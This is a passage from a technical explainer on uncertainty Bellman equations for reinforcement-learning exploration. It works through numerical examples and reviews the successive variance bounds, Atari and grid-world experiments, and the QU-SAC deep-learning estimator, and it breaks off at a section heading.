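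$$100^2 \times \Big(\frac{0.0025}{0.45} + \frac{0.0025}{0.55}\Big) = 101.0$$

The same calculation at the start, with 0.65 and 0.35, gives 109.9. The bound there is $109.9 + 0.65 \times 101.0 = 175.5$, about 11 times the true value variance of 15.7. Much of the excess comes from $Q_{\max}$, because the formula uses this largest possible value for every outcome, including losing, which is worth nothing.

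### Why variances add over steps and standard deviations do not

The usual way to make an agent explore is to add a bonus to the reward at each state, proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's estimate there. The bonuses then add up over an episode like any other reward. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a small example to show the problem with this approach.

At the start, the agent chooses between two actions. One ends the episode with a single reward of variance $\sigma^2$. The other leads through a chain of $H$ states, each with an independent reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. The agent knows the transitions but not the mean rewards, and has tried each action $n$ times.

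For the single reward, the variance of the estimated mean is $\sigma^2/n$. Each reward in the chain has an estimate with variance $\sigma^2/(Hn)$, and there are $H$ of them, so the total for the chain is also $\sigma^2/n$. The agent is equally unsure about both actions, and the UBE gives exactly this answer. Adding standard deviations along the chain instead gives

$$H \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}$$

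This bonus is $\sqrt{H}$ times the true standard deviation. With $\sigma = 1$, 100 tries and a chain of $H = 10$ states, the true standard deviation is 0.1 for both actions, but the chain gets a bonus of 0.32. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward for the two bonuses to be equal.

O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this case with ten states and a mean of 1 for the single reward and 0 for the chain. Over 500 random seeds, an agent guided by the UBE quickly settled on the better action. An agent with a per-step bonus took much longer, even with a tuned bonus size.

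Variances add here because the errors at different states are independent and partly cancel. When an error is shared across steps, it doesn't cancel, and standard deviations add instead. For example, the position error of the robot with an unknown drift, from the discussion of rollouts, has a standard deviation that grows by 0.1 with every step.

### A tighter local uncertainty

Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, kept the recursion and replaced the local uncertainty with

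$$w(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V(s')\Big)$$

where $\bar V(s')$ is the value of the next state averaged over the posterior. It measures how much the models disagree about the expected value one step ahead, so uncertainty about where the agent goes next counts only if the possible next states have different values.

The proof applies the law of total variance to the value, conditioning on the rewards and transitions of the current step. The conditional mean is $\hat r + \sum \hat p \bar V$, and its variance is exactly $w$. The remaining variance comes from uncertainty about the values of later states, and the weighted-average inequality bounds it as before. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is never larger than the one from O'Donoghue and colleagues.

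In the two-step example, $w$ is 5.06 at the start and 25 at the halfway state, the same numbers as in Mannor and colleagues' formula. The bound at the start is $5.06 + 0.65 \times 25 = 21.3$.

| State | True value variance | Bound of Zhou and colleagues | Bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 25 | 25 | 101.0 |
| Start | 15.7 | 21.3 | 175.5 |

The only difference from the approximation of 15.6 is that 0.65 is not squared. An error in the halfway state's value changes the start state's value by 65% as much, which multiplies the variance by $0.65^2$. The recursion multiplies it by 0.65, which would be right only if the values of all possible next states were off by the same amount. Here the other next state is the end of the episode, whose value is certain. Luis and colleagues later derived a recursion without this overestimate.

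The difference between the two bounds grows with the length of the episode. Zhou and colleagues compared them on a corridor where, at each state, the agent thinks it equally likely that stepping forward gives a reward of 1 and continues the episode or that it gives no reward and ends the episode. The policy steps forward half the time and otherwise stops. If the unknowns at different states are independent, the value of stepping forward from the start of a ten-step corridor has a variance of 0.51. The bound of Zhou and colleagues is 0.59, and the older bound is about 134. In a corridor of 100 steps, the variance and the newer bound stay the same, but the older bound rises to about 13,300 because $Q_{\max}$ grows with the horizon while the expected value does not.

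Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, POMBU, estimates the bound from an ensemble of five dynamics networks and one value network. At each step of a rollout, every ensemble member predicts a reward and a next state, and the value network evaluates the predicted states. The variance of the five results is the local uncertainty at that step, and the algorithm adds up these local uncertainties backwards along the rollout. In a training run of about 12 hours, this computation took about 1.4 minutes.

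They tested the estimates on a point moving in two or three dimensions, dividing the errors in predicted values by the estimated standard deviations. Once the value network had trained enough, the ratios roughly followed a standard normal distribution, as they should. But both the environment and the policy were deterministic, and Luis and colleagues show that the bound is tight in that case, so the test could not show how loose the bound becomes when transitions are random.

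POMBU uses the estimate to discourage changes to the policy where values are uncertain, and to encourage exploration there when it collects data. On a simulated running robot with episodes of 200 steps, it reached an average return of 852 (standard deviation 21) after 200,000 real steps, compared with 449 (standard deviation 226) for the same algorithm without either use of uncertainty. On tasks of 1,000 steps, POMBU had the highest return of six model-based methods on a four-legged robot, but less than half the return of the best method on the running robot.

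### When the bound can fail

Both proofs require the uncertainty at one state to be independent of the uncertainty at later states. O'Donoghue and colleagues derive this from the assumption that states never recur, but it also requires the posterior to be independent across states, which Zhou and colleagues state as a separate assumption.

A task whose states do recur can satisfy the first assumption if the learner makes a separate copy of each state for each time step, but the copies share the same unknown probabilities. In the version of the two-step example with 100 draws from the halfway state, the value variance is 250,000. The recursion of Zhou and colleagues adds 25 for each draw and gives 2,500, a hundredth of the true variance. The older bound stays above the true variance, but only because it is about 400 times too large. Estimating $\beta$ separately for each copy would restore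 independence, but the learner would then have to learn the same probability 100 times.

Neural networks have the same problem even when no state repeats, because they generalise, so an error at one state usually comes with similar errors at nearby states. Zhou and colleagues note that their assumption matches model-based methods that pick a new ensemble member at every step. For the drifting robot after 20 steps, the recursion and these rollouts both give a variance of 0.2 instead of 4.0.

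### What a loose bound costs

In the two-step example, the bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues is 4 times too large at the halfway state and 11 times too large at the start. Because these factors differ, an agent can't correct the bound with a single constant. An agent that acts on the bound will explore some parts of the environment far longer than it needs to.

Markou and Rasmussen (2019) tested this on small exploration tasks. Luis and colleagues report that the bound was loose in these tests and that the excess variance increased the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, write that the exact bound is "too loose in most cases", and that practical versions therefore choose the constant by trial and error. If the constant is smaller than the theory requires, the result may no longer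 be an upper bound.

### Estimating local uncertainty in practice

With few states, visit counts are enough. Suppose the rewards are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the transitions have a Dirichlet prior. If the agent has taken an action $n$ times in a state and it can lead to $k$ next states, O'Donoghue and colleagues show that

$$\nu(s,a) \le \frac{\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2\,k}{n}$$

If $k$ is the same everywhere, this is a constant divided by the number of visits. It does not depend on the values of the next states, so an action gets the same local uncertainty whether it leads to a cliff or to one of two identical corridors. The bound is also looser than $\nu$. With the Dirichlet counts that match the two-step posterior, 90 at the start and 98 at the halfway state, the formula gives a bound of 355 instead of 175.5.

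When there are too many states to count, the agent needs a substitute for $1/n$ that carries over between similar states. O'Donoghue and colleagues first consider values that are linear in a vector of features, $Q(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, with the weights $w_a$ fitted by least squares. Let $\Phi_a$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the states where the agent took action $a$. If the training targets are independent and have variance 1, the estimate at a state has variance

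$$\phi(s)^\top \Sigma_a\, \phi(s), \qquad \Sigma_a = (\Phi_a^\top \Phi_a)^{-1}$$

If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, this is exactly $1/n$. Otherwise, a state that resembles familiar ones gets a low uncertainty even if the agent has never visited it. The agent can update $\Sigma_a$ after each step without inverting the matrix again:

$$\Sigma_a \leftarrow \Sigma_a - \frac{\Sigma_a\,\phi\,\phi^\top \Sigma_a}{1 + \phi^\top \Sigma_a\,\phi}$$

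As a side effect, the estimate depends on the size of the features. If the agent has seen a single feature four times with the value 1, the uncertainty at a state with that value is 1/4. At a new state where the feature is 0.5, the uncertainty is 1/16, as if the agent had been there 16 times.

A neural network usually ends in a linear layer, so the method treats the output of the layer before it as the features $\phi(s)$ and ignores any uncertainty about how the network computes them. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that the network learns features that help it earn reward, such as the position of the ball in the game Breakout, and learns to ignore changes in the background. A novelty measure based on these features is therefore less likely to reward the agent for seeing irrelevant changes.

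Zhou and colleagues object to estimating uncertainty from counts of real data when the agent plans with a learned model. The estimated uncertainty falls as the agent collects more data, even if the model is too simple to fit the environment and its predictions stay wrong.

### The Atari test of 2018

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the recursion on 57 Atari games by modifying DQN, a well-known agent that learns action values with a neural network. DQN explores by sometimes taking a random action. The modified agent has a second output that predicts $u$, which it trains towards the local uncertainty plus $\gamma^2$ times the predicted $u$ at the next step. It then chooses

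$$a = \arg\max_b \Big( Q(s,b) + c\,\zeta_b \sqrt{u(s,b)} \Big)$$

where each $\zeta_b$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with a lower estimated value still gets chosen sometimes if its value is uncertain enough.

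One version of the agent updated $u$ from the next step only, and another added up the local uncertainty over 150 steps before each update, which spreads information about distant uncertainty faster. A further agent received the square root of the local uncertainty as a reward bonus. All of them trained for 200 million frames per game, with three seeds. The scores are percentages of an expert human's score:

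| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79.4 | 688.6 | 21 |
| DQN with reward bonus | 76.7 | 472.9 | 24 |
| UBE, one step | 94.5 | 776.4 | 26 |
| UBE, 150 steps | 126.4 | 439.9 | 35 |

The 150-step version had the highest median but the lowest mean, because of one game, Atlantis, where DQN scored 28,663% and the 150-step version 6,890%. Without Atlantis, the mean is 189% for DQN and 325% for the 150-step version. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the 150-step version scored around 3,000 points, but only after 500 million frames and with a larger $c$.

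The reward bonus did worse than either version of the UBE, which fits the argument about adding standard deviations. But the bonus agent also kept DQN's random exploration, so the comparison does not isolate that effect. O'Donoghue and colleagues had the UBE agent learn values exactly as DQN does, so its advantage over DQN must come from how it explores. That advantage does not show that $u$ estimated the value variance accurately, or even bounded it.

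The deep version breaks most of the theorem's assumptions, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call it a heuristic. Atari games can return to earlier states, which the theorem rules out. The policy changes while the agent estimates its uncertainty, but the theorem requires a fixed policy. The last-layer formula only approximates the local uncertainty, and the network only approximately solves the recursion. The main test used $c = 0.01$, chosen by a search over settings.

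Imagawa and colleagues combined the recursion with proximal policy optimization, a model-free method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. For the local uncertainty, they used a learned measure of novelty, the error of one network in predicting the output of another, randomly initialised network. On a small grid with two rewarding tiles, their agent learned faster than one that used the same novelty measure as a plain reward bonus. On six Atari games, they reported faster learning only on Frostbite, where the gain was smaller than on the grid. They concluded that a better estimate of local uncertainty could improve the method.

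Some recent model-based methods still use the recursion. *Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to propose new starting states for imagined rollouts, and rates each proposal partly by an uncertainty estimate propagated backwards with the factor $\gamma^2$. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, its agent learned 1.67 times as fast on average as DreamerV3, which starts its rollouts from observed states. But Mind Dreamer sums expected information gain, not variance, along the way to a proposed state, so the 2018 theorem does not make the total a bound on the value variance.

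## An exact recursion for the variance of a value estimate

At the start of the two-step example, the bound of Zhou and colleagues is 21.3, which is 36% above the true value variance of 15.7. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local uncertainty that corrects this overestimate. With it, the recursion gives the exact value variance under the same assumptions as the earlier bounds.

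### The derivation

Fix a policy, and let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under it, with the choice of action already averaged in. The agent is unsure about $P$. Let $V(s)$ be the value in a model drawn from the posterior, and let $\bar P$ and $\bar V$ be the posterior averages. If the agent knows the rewards, the Bellman equation in each model is

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s')$$

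The reward is a constant, so it drops out of the variance. Call the value variance $U(s)$. Since a variance is the mean square minus the squared mean,

$$U(s) = \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{s'} P\,V(s')\Big)^2\Big] - \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} P\,V(s')\Big]\Big)^2$$

Inside one model, the sum $\sum P\,V(s')$ is the mean of the next state's value. Its square therefore equals the mean square minus the variance:

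$$\Big(\sum_{s'} P\,V(s')\Big)^2 = \sum_{s'} P\,V(s')^2 - \mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P}\big(V(s')\big)$$

Now average this over the posterior. If $P(s' \mid s)$ is independent of $V(s')$, the average of $P\,V(s')^2$ is $\bar P\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')^2]$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{s'} P\,V(s')\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{s'} \bar P\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')^2] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P}(V(s'))\big]$$

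The other term needs the same two steps in the mean model. By independence, $\mathbb{E}[\sum P\,V(s')] = \sum \bar P\,\bar V(s')$, and

$$\Big(\sum_{s'} \bar P\,\bar V(s')\Big)^2 = \sum_{s'} \bar P\,\bar V(s')^2 - \mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim \bar P}\big(\bar V(s')\big)$$

Subtract the last equation from the one before it. The difference $\mathbb{E}[V(s')^2] - \bar V(s')^2$ is the value variance at the next state, so

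$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\,U(s')$$

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\bar P}\big(\bar V(s')\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P}\big(V(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the exact uncertainty Bellman equation. Every step of the derivation is an equality, whereas the earlier proofs replaced the variance of a weighted average with an upper bound.

The independence follows from the two assumptions behind the earlier bounds, that no state occurs twice in an episode and that the posterior is independent across states. If the agent is also unsure about the rewards, the right-hand side also includes the variance of the mean immediate reward, provided that rewards are independent across states and independent of the transitions under the posterior. The derivation for action values is the same, with the next state-action pair in place of the next state.

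### Subtracting the noise one step at a time

The value variance is the total variance of the return minus the average return variance, and the exact recursion does this subtraction at every step. Sobel's recursion in the mean model gives the total variance, and its one-step term is the left part of $u$. Averaging Sobel's recursion over the posterior gives the average return variance, and its one-step term is the right part. Both recursions carry variance from later steps back through $\gamma^2 \bar P$, so their difference does too.

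At the start of the two-step example, the subtraction looks like this:

| | Next step | Later steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance (mean model) | 460.69 | 1,608.75 | 2,069.44 |
| Average return variance | 461.25 | 1,592.50 | 2,053.75 |
| Difference | −0.56 | 16.25 | 15.69 |

The first row is again Sobel's recursion in the mean model. In the second row, the next-step entry is the average of $\delta(1-\delta)$ (0.225) times the average squared value of the halfway state (2,050). The local uncertainty at the halfway state is $2{,}475 - 2{,}450 = 25$, so the later steps contribute $0.65 \times 25 = 16.25$. Adding the local uncertainty at the start, −0.56, gives a value variance of 15.69 there. Luis and colleagues report the same local uncertainties and variance, rounded to −0.6, 25.0 and 15.7.

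This formula is a poor way to compute $u$ from a few sampled models because, as with the subtraction over a whole episode, a 1% error in either large number would be much larger than the difference between them.

### What the older bound miscounts

A second way of writing $u$ avoids the large numbers and shows where the older bound goes wrong. The local uncertainty of Zhou and colleagues is $w(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\sum P\,\bar V(s')\big)$, the disagreement between models about the expected value one step ahead. Luis and colleagues prove that

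$$u(s) = w(s) - g(s), \qquad g(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P}\big(V(s') - \bar V(s')\big)\big]$$

The quantity $V(s') - \bar V(s')$ is the difference between one model's value for the next state and the average over models. The gap $g$ measures how much this difference varies across the possible next states. Because $g$ is an average of variances, it cannot be negative, so $u$ is never larger than $w$. The two recursions differ only in their local terms, $u$ and $w$, so the solution with $w$ is at least as large as the solution with $u$. This gives a second proof that the result of Zhou and colleagues is an upper bound.

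In the two-step example, a model's value for the halfway state is either 5 above or 5 below the average, and the value of a finished episode is the same in every model. The gap at the start is therefore $0.225 \times 25 = 5.63$, and $u = 5.06 - 5.63 = -0.56$.

This 5.63 is the excess that the older recursion passes back from the halfway state, 16.25 instead of $25 \times \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = 10.63$.

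The bound can be much looser in a larger example. An agent passes through ten fair coin flips, whose odds it knows, and ends at one of 1,024 prizes. Its uncertainty about the size of each prize is independent of the others and has variance 25. The value at the start is the average of the 1,024 prizes, so its variance is $25/1{,}024$, or about 0.024. The older recursion gives 25, because $w$ is zero at every flip when the odds are known, and nothing else reduces the variance. In the exact recursion, the local uncertainty at each flip is minus half the variance of each next state's value, so the variance halves at each of the ten flips.

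The gap is zero when there is no epistemic uncertainty, when both the environment and the policy are deterministic, or when every possible next state has the same deviation. The third case arises, for example, when a random fork leads into two corridors that rejoin before a single uncertain reward. Luis and colleagues write that the gap vanishes only in the first two cases, which is slightly too strong.

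### Negative local uncertainty, and clipping

The local uncertainty $u$ can be negative because it is not a variance. It is the new uncertainty at this step, $w$, minus a correction for the later uncertainty, which the recursion passes back in full. If the agent knew that $\delta$ is exactly 0.65, then at the start $w$ would be 0 and $u$ would be −5.69. The value variance would be $16.25 - 5.69 = 10.56$, which is the correct $0.65^2 \times 25$.

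If the assumptions fail or the agent estimates $u$ from samples, the negative terms can outweigh the positive ones and make the recursion return a negative variance, which has no real square root to use as a standard deviation. Luis and colleagues therefore replace $u$ with $\max(u_{\min}, u)$. With $u_{\min} = 0$, the result cannot be negative, and under the theorem's assumptions it lies between the true variance and the older bound.

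Clipping raises the estimate only slightly at the start of the two-step example, from 15.69 to 16.25. In the coin-flip example, it sets all ten negative terms to zero, which brings the estimate back up to 25. The clipped recursion improves on the older one only at states where the models' predictions of what happens next still differ.

### A state that repeats

The requirement that the agent never return to a state is the harder problem. A small task from Benyamine and colleagues violates it. The task has a single state, which gives a reward of 1 at each step and then repeats with probability $X$; otherwise the episode ends. The agent treats all values of $X$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The discount factor is 0.9.

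The value in a model with a given $X$ is $1/(1-0.9X)$, which ranges from 1 to 10. Its mean is $\ln(10)/0.9 \approx 2.56$ and its mean square is 10, so its variance is $\approx 3.45$.

For the recursion of Zhou and colleagues, $w$ is the variance of $X$, which is 1/12, times the squared average value, or 0.545. The agent expects to return with probability 0.5, so the bound $W$ solves

$$W = 0.81 \times 0.545 + 0.81 \times 0.5\,W$$

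and $W = 0.74$. The "upper bound" is less than a quarter of the true variance. The exact recursion does no better:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| True value variance | 3.45 |
| Recursion of Zhou and colleagues | 0.74 |
| Exact recursion, $u$ as total minus noise | 0.86 |
| Exact recursion, $u$ as $w - g$ | 0.42 |

The two expressions for $u$ are equal only when the assumptions hold, and here one is twice the other. One of them also exceeds the recursion that is supposed to be its upper bound.

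The derivation fails where it replaces the average of $P\,V(s')^2$ with a product of averages. A model with a high $X$ has both a high chance of returning and a high value on return, so the average of $X V^2$ is 8.27, but the derivation uses $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

More data shrinks the variance, but the recursion still underestimates it. Suppose the agent has observed the state 100 times and it repeated 50 times. The true value variance is then about 0.023, while the recursion of Zhou and colleagues gives 0.011. When the posterior is narrow, the true variance is $V^2(1-\gamma^2 X)$ times the recursion's answer. This factor is about 2 here, but it is 75 for a state that the agent leaves once in a hundred steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. The small-error formula that Mannor and colleagues derived for the catalogue company gives 0.021 with 100 observations, which is much closer to the true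 variance, because it squares the expected number of visits.

The same state can also produce a negative variance. If $X$ is 0.88 or 0.92 with equal probability, the true value variance is 0.25, but the exact recursion with $u = w - g$ gives −0.03. Clipping this to zero would make the agent treat the value as certain.

### One copy of the state for every time step

The usual way to avoid repeated states is to copy each state once per time step, which *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) calls "unrolling". Because this works for any task with a fixed number of steps, Luis and colleagues call the assumption that states never repeat "non-restrictive" in their 2023 papers.

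But the recursion treats the copies as independent, even though they share one unknown probability, as the 100 draws from the halfway state did. Benyamine and colleagues call transition probabilities "static" if they are drawn once and then stay fixed, and "resampled" if they are drawn again at each step.

With a fresh $X$ at every step, the repeating state's average value is 1.82 instead of 2.56, and the variance of its value is 0.31 instead of 3.45. The variance is lower because high and low draws partly cancel over an episode, as noise does. As the theorem guarantees, the exact recursion gives 0.31 for the unrolled task, but that task is a different environment from the original.

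In most reinforcement learning problems, the probabilities don't change from step to step in unrelated ways, so resampling is the wrong model. It would be right for a problem where they do, as the demand for a fashion item might from season to season.

Carlos Luis's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Luis Goncalves, 2025), is more cautious. It states that the results do not hold in general when states can recur, and treats the unrolled task as an approximation that improves as the number of steps grows. More steps do reduce the error from cutting the episode short, but they don't remove the error from treating copies of the same state as independent. As more independent copies of the repeating state are added, the variance levels off at 0.31.

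### Turning the variance into exploration

Luis and colleagues tested whether the tighter estimate helps an agent explore. The agent keeps a Dirichlet posterior over transitions and a Gaussian one over rewards. It repeatedly draws five models from the posterior, solves the Bellman equation in each, and averages the resulting action values into $\bar Q$. It then looks for the policy that maximises

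$$\bar Q + \lambda\sqrt{\hat U}$$

where $\hat U$ is the estimated value variance and the risk parameter $\lambda$ is 1. They compared three estimates of $\hat U$: the exact recursion with clipping, the recursion of Zhou and colleagues, and the plain variance of the five action values.

The obvious alternative is the plain variance of the values across the five models, which the agent has already solved. It needs neither of the two assumptions, so it works for states that repeat. But five models are a small sample, and in the two-step example they would leave a standard error of about half the value variance. Luis and colleagues suggest that their local terms suffer less from small samples because the terms are small in magnitude. Another possible reason is that the recursion combines estimates from many states, whose sampling errors partly cancel.

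The fourth method in the comparison, posterior sampling, never computes a variance. Luis and colleagues used the version that Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy published in 2013. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model from the posterior, finds the best policy for that model, and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior and draws again. Sometimes an unexplored region is valuable in the sampled model, so the agent goes there. Because it keeps the same model for the whole episode, it can carry out a long plan to reach a distant place instead of switching plans at every step. Luis and colleagues chose posterior sampling because it usually outperforms recent methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

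Suppose the agent can play either the two-step task or a lottery known to be worth 33.5 per episode. The task is the better choice under only one of the four models, the one worth 35, so an agent using posterior sampling plays the task in a quarter of the episodes until it learns more. An agent that adds one standard deviation to the average rates the task at $29.25 + 3.96 = 33.2$ if it uses the exact variance, so it plays the lottery. If it uses the bound of Zhou and colleagues, it rates the task at 33.9 and plays the task.

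### DeepSea

DeepSea is a standard test of whether an agent can explore with a long plan. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a square grid with $L$ rows and $L$ columns. At every step it moves down one row and either left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/L$, each move to the left gives 0, and reaching the bottom-right corner gives 1. The best policy is to go right every time. Until the agent reaches that corner, it sees only the penalties for moving right. On a grid with 40 rows, an agent that moves at random would reach the corner about once in a trillion episodes.

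Each method ran for 1,000 episodes with five random seeds, on grids with 10 to 40 rows. Luis and colleagues measured total regret, which here is roughly the number of episodes in which the agent missed the reward. They also measured learning time, which is the first episode at which the agent has found the reward in at least 10% of its episodes so far.

The exact recursion had the lowest regret at every grid size. It also had the shortest learning time, which grew the least as the grid got larger. It clearly outperformed the recursion of Zhou and colleagues. All three methods that use a variance learned faster than posterior sampling.

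The win over Zhou and colleagues comes from noise in the agent's beliefs, which the older bound miscounts. That bound is tight when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. Moves in DeepSea are deterministic, but the agent doesn't know this. Its prior spreads over every cell in the grid, with pseudo-counts that sum to $L$. To speed up learning, Luis and colleagues also counted each observed transition $L$ times, for all methods. After one visit, the agent therefore gives the next state it saw a probability of about one half, and after nine visits about 0.9.

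Those beliefs also include models in which the agent can return to earlier cells, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply even here. Luis and colleagues nonetheless allowed slightly negative local uncertainties in DeepSea, with $u_{\min} = -0.05$. They argued that this is consistent with the theory because the real grid has no loops, but they also reported choosing it because it improved their method's results. The other methods had no corresponding setting.

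Further tests on grids with 20 and 30 rows support the result. The exact recursion did well with as few as two sampled models, while the plain variance improved as the number of models grew from 2 to 20. In a separate comparison, Luis Goncalves found that three theoretically equivalent ways of writing the local uncertainty performed about equally well.

### Seven rooms

The other test has loops and uses a grid of 181 states, made up of seven connected rooms that are each five cells by five. The agent starts in the centre of the middle room, where the reward is 0.01. The leftmost room has a reward of 0.1 at its centre, and the rightmost room has a reward of 1, where the agent stays once it arrives. An episode lasts 40 steps. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise to a random neighbouring cell. Here $u_{\min}$ was zero.

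Over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds, the exact recursion again had the lowest regret, well below that of posterior sampling. The plain variance of the five values did much worse than either recursion. Luis and colleagues explain that it gave larger estimates, so the agent needed more episodes before it stopped exploring.

This explanation fits the data, but larger estimates are not necessarily less accurate. The agent can return to any cell in this grid, and for the repeating state both recursions gave estimates several times too small. The plain variance may be closer to the truth here and still lead to more regret, because $\lambda = 1$ makes the agent too optimistic for this task. A smaller $\lambda$ might have given the plain variance the same advantage. Luis and colleagues varied $\lambda$ only in DeepSea, where they raised it from 1 to 3. The regret of every method rose with it, which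 suggests that 1 may already have been too high.

The tests therefore show that the exact recursion is a useful exploration signal on two small grids, but not that it estimates the value variance accurately when states recur. Checking this would have taken little compute, because a computer can solve a thousand sampled models with 181 states in seconds and compare each estimate with the variance of their values.

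## Learning the variance of values with neural networks

On a small grid, a computer can keep a posterior for each state and solve for the values exactly. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the agent needs neural networks for both its dynamics model and its critics. Luis and colleagues adapted their recursion to this setting in QU-SAC (Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic), but they had to change the local term, which also changed the quantity that the recursion estimates.

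### Why the exact recursion does not carry over

Deep learning doesn't provide an explicit posterior from which to sample models, so QU-SAC uses an ensemble of five probabilistic networks and treats them as equally likely. Luis and colleagues doubled the spread of the networks' initial weights because this made the models more diverse early in training. Young's result for linear models suggests that the size of QU-SAC's variance estimates probably depends on this spread.

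The values are also approximate. The exact local uncertainty is $u = w - g$, and errors in the critics can easily be larger than the difference. For continuous tasks, Luis and colleagues dropped the correction $g$ and kept $w$, the local uncertainty of Zhou and colleagues. In their earlier version, each ensemble member $i$ predicted one next state $s'_i$, the policy picked an action $a'_i$ there, and the average critic $\bar Q$ evaluated the result:

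$$\hat w(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\bar Q(s'_i, a'_i)\big)$$

In a noisy environment, this formula also includes the noise, because each member contributes a single random next state. In the two-step example, its average would be 461 at the start and 2,475 at the halfway state, and the recursion would then return 2,069, the total variance of the return.

In practice, $\hat w$ averaged only about 0.001 across many environments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a local term of 0.001 at every step adds up to a variance of about 0.05, and Luis and colleagues found it hard to train a network on such small targets.

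The terms stayed small even where the individual critics gave very different values. Luis and colleagues explain that this may be because the average critic is nearly flat around the predicted states, or because the dynamics models predict similar next states. Errors that persist over a rollout probably contribute too, because one-step terms capture little of their effect, as with the drifting robot.

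### The estimator in QU-SAC

QU-SAC therefore takes its local term from the critics, in five steps:

1. Train the five dynamics networks on the real transitions.
2. Simulate short rollouts (five steps in the online tests) from states in the real data. Each network generates its own rollouts and stores them in its own buffer. A sixth buffer holds rollouts that switch to a random network at every step.
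3. Train one critic $Q_i$ for each network, only on that network's buffer. The target is $r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$, plus the bonus that Soft Actor-Critic gives for randomness in the policy. A slowly updated copy of the same critic supplies $Q_i(s',a')$.
4. Compute the disagreement among the critics, $\hat w_{ub}(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(Q_i(s,a)\big)$.
5. Train a further network, the U-net, on the sixth buffer, with the target

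$$z = \gamma^2\, \hat w_{ub}(s,a) + \gamma^2\, U(s',a')$$

The policy then maximises $\bar Q + \lambda\sqrt{U}$, with a positive $\lambda$ for exploration and a negative one for caution.

Each critic approximately solves the Bellman equation of one dynamics model. Noise within that model averages out during training, leaving the difference between the models' values. The new local term also takes much less compute than $\hat w$, since it needs one pass through the critics and no predictions from the dynamics networks.

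### What the substitution gives up

The disagreement at a state already estimates the whole value variance there, including the uncertainty about later steps, so the recursion counts that later uncertainty twice.

In the two-step example, suppose each of the four models has one exact critic. The critics' variance is 25 at the halfway state and 15.7 at the start, so the U-net's target at the start is $15.7 + 0.65 \times 25 = 31.9$.

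| Estimate | Halfway | Start |
|---|---|---|
| True value variance | 25 | 15.7 |
| Disagreement among exact critics | 25 | 15.7 |
| Bound of Zhou and colleagues | 25 | 21.3 |
| QU-SAC's recursion | 25 | 31.9 |

The excess grows with distance from the source of the uncertainty. In an undiscounted corridor of ten steps that ends in a prize whose size has a variance of 25, the value variance is 25 everywhere, but QU-SAC's recursion gives 25 next to the prize and 250 at the entrance. If the critics disagree equally at every step of a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the recursion inflates the variance about 49 times and the standard deviation seven times. Tuning $\lambda$ can compensate for a constant factor, but not for one that varies between states.

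Luis and colleagues state without proof that the solution is an upper bound on the value variance, provided that there are infinitely many critics drawn from the true distribution of values. This is nearly right, because the solution contains $\gamma^2$ times the full value variance, and the terms the recursion adds are all positive or zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the solution can therefore be at most 2% too low.

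The argument doesn't require that states never repeat or that errors at different states are independent. In the single-state task that repeats with unknown probability, the true variance is 3.45. The recursion of Zhou and colleagues gives 0.74, and QU-SAC's gives 4.70. So QU-SAC's bound is looser than the older one when those assumptions hold, but less likely to underestimate the variance when they don't.

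The implementation weakens this guarantee slightly. The U-net learns a logarithm of its target, which makes training easier, and then converts its prediction back. When the next state is random, converting the average logarithm back gives less than the average target. At the start of the two-step example, this lowers the estimate from 31.9 to 29.3.

An alternative is to skip the U-net and use the critics' disagreement directly. If the critics are accurate and the ensemble represents the posterior, this disagreement is an unbiased estimate of the posterior variance of values. The estimate is noisy with only five models, and the U-net doesn't remove this error because its local terms come from the same five critics.

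Luis and colleagues argue that the U-net gives a stronger signal than raw disagreement because it spreads the uncertainty backwards, which keeps an agent exploring when its critics have begun to agree. In their offline tests, the U-net led to better policies than raw disagreement with one critic per model (average scores of 70.4 and 55.8) and slightly worse ones with two (70.2 and 72.7). These scores measure policies, so they don't show which estimate was closer to the value variance.

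### Critics that share their targets

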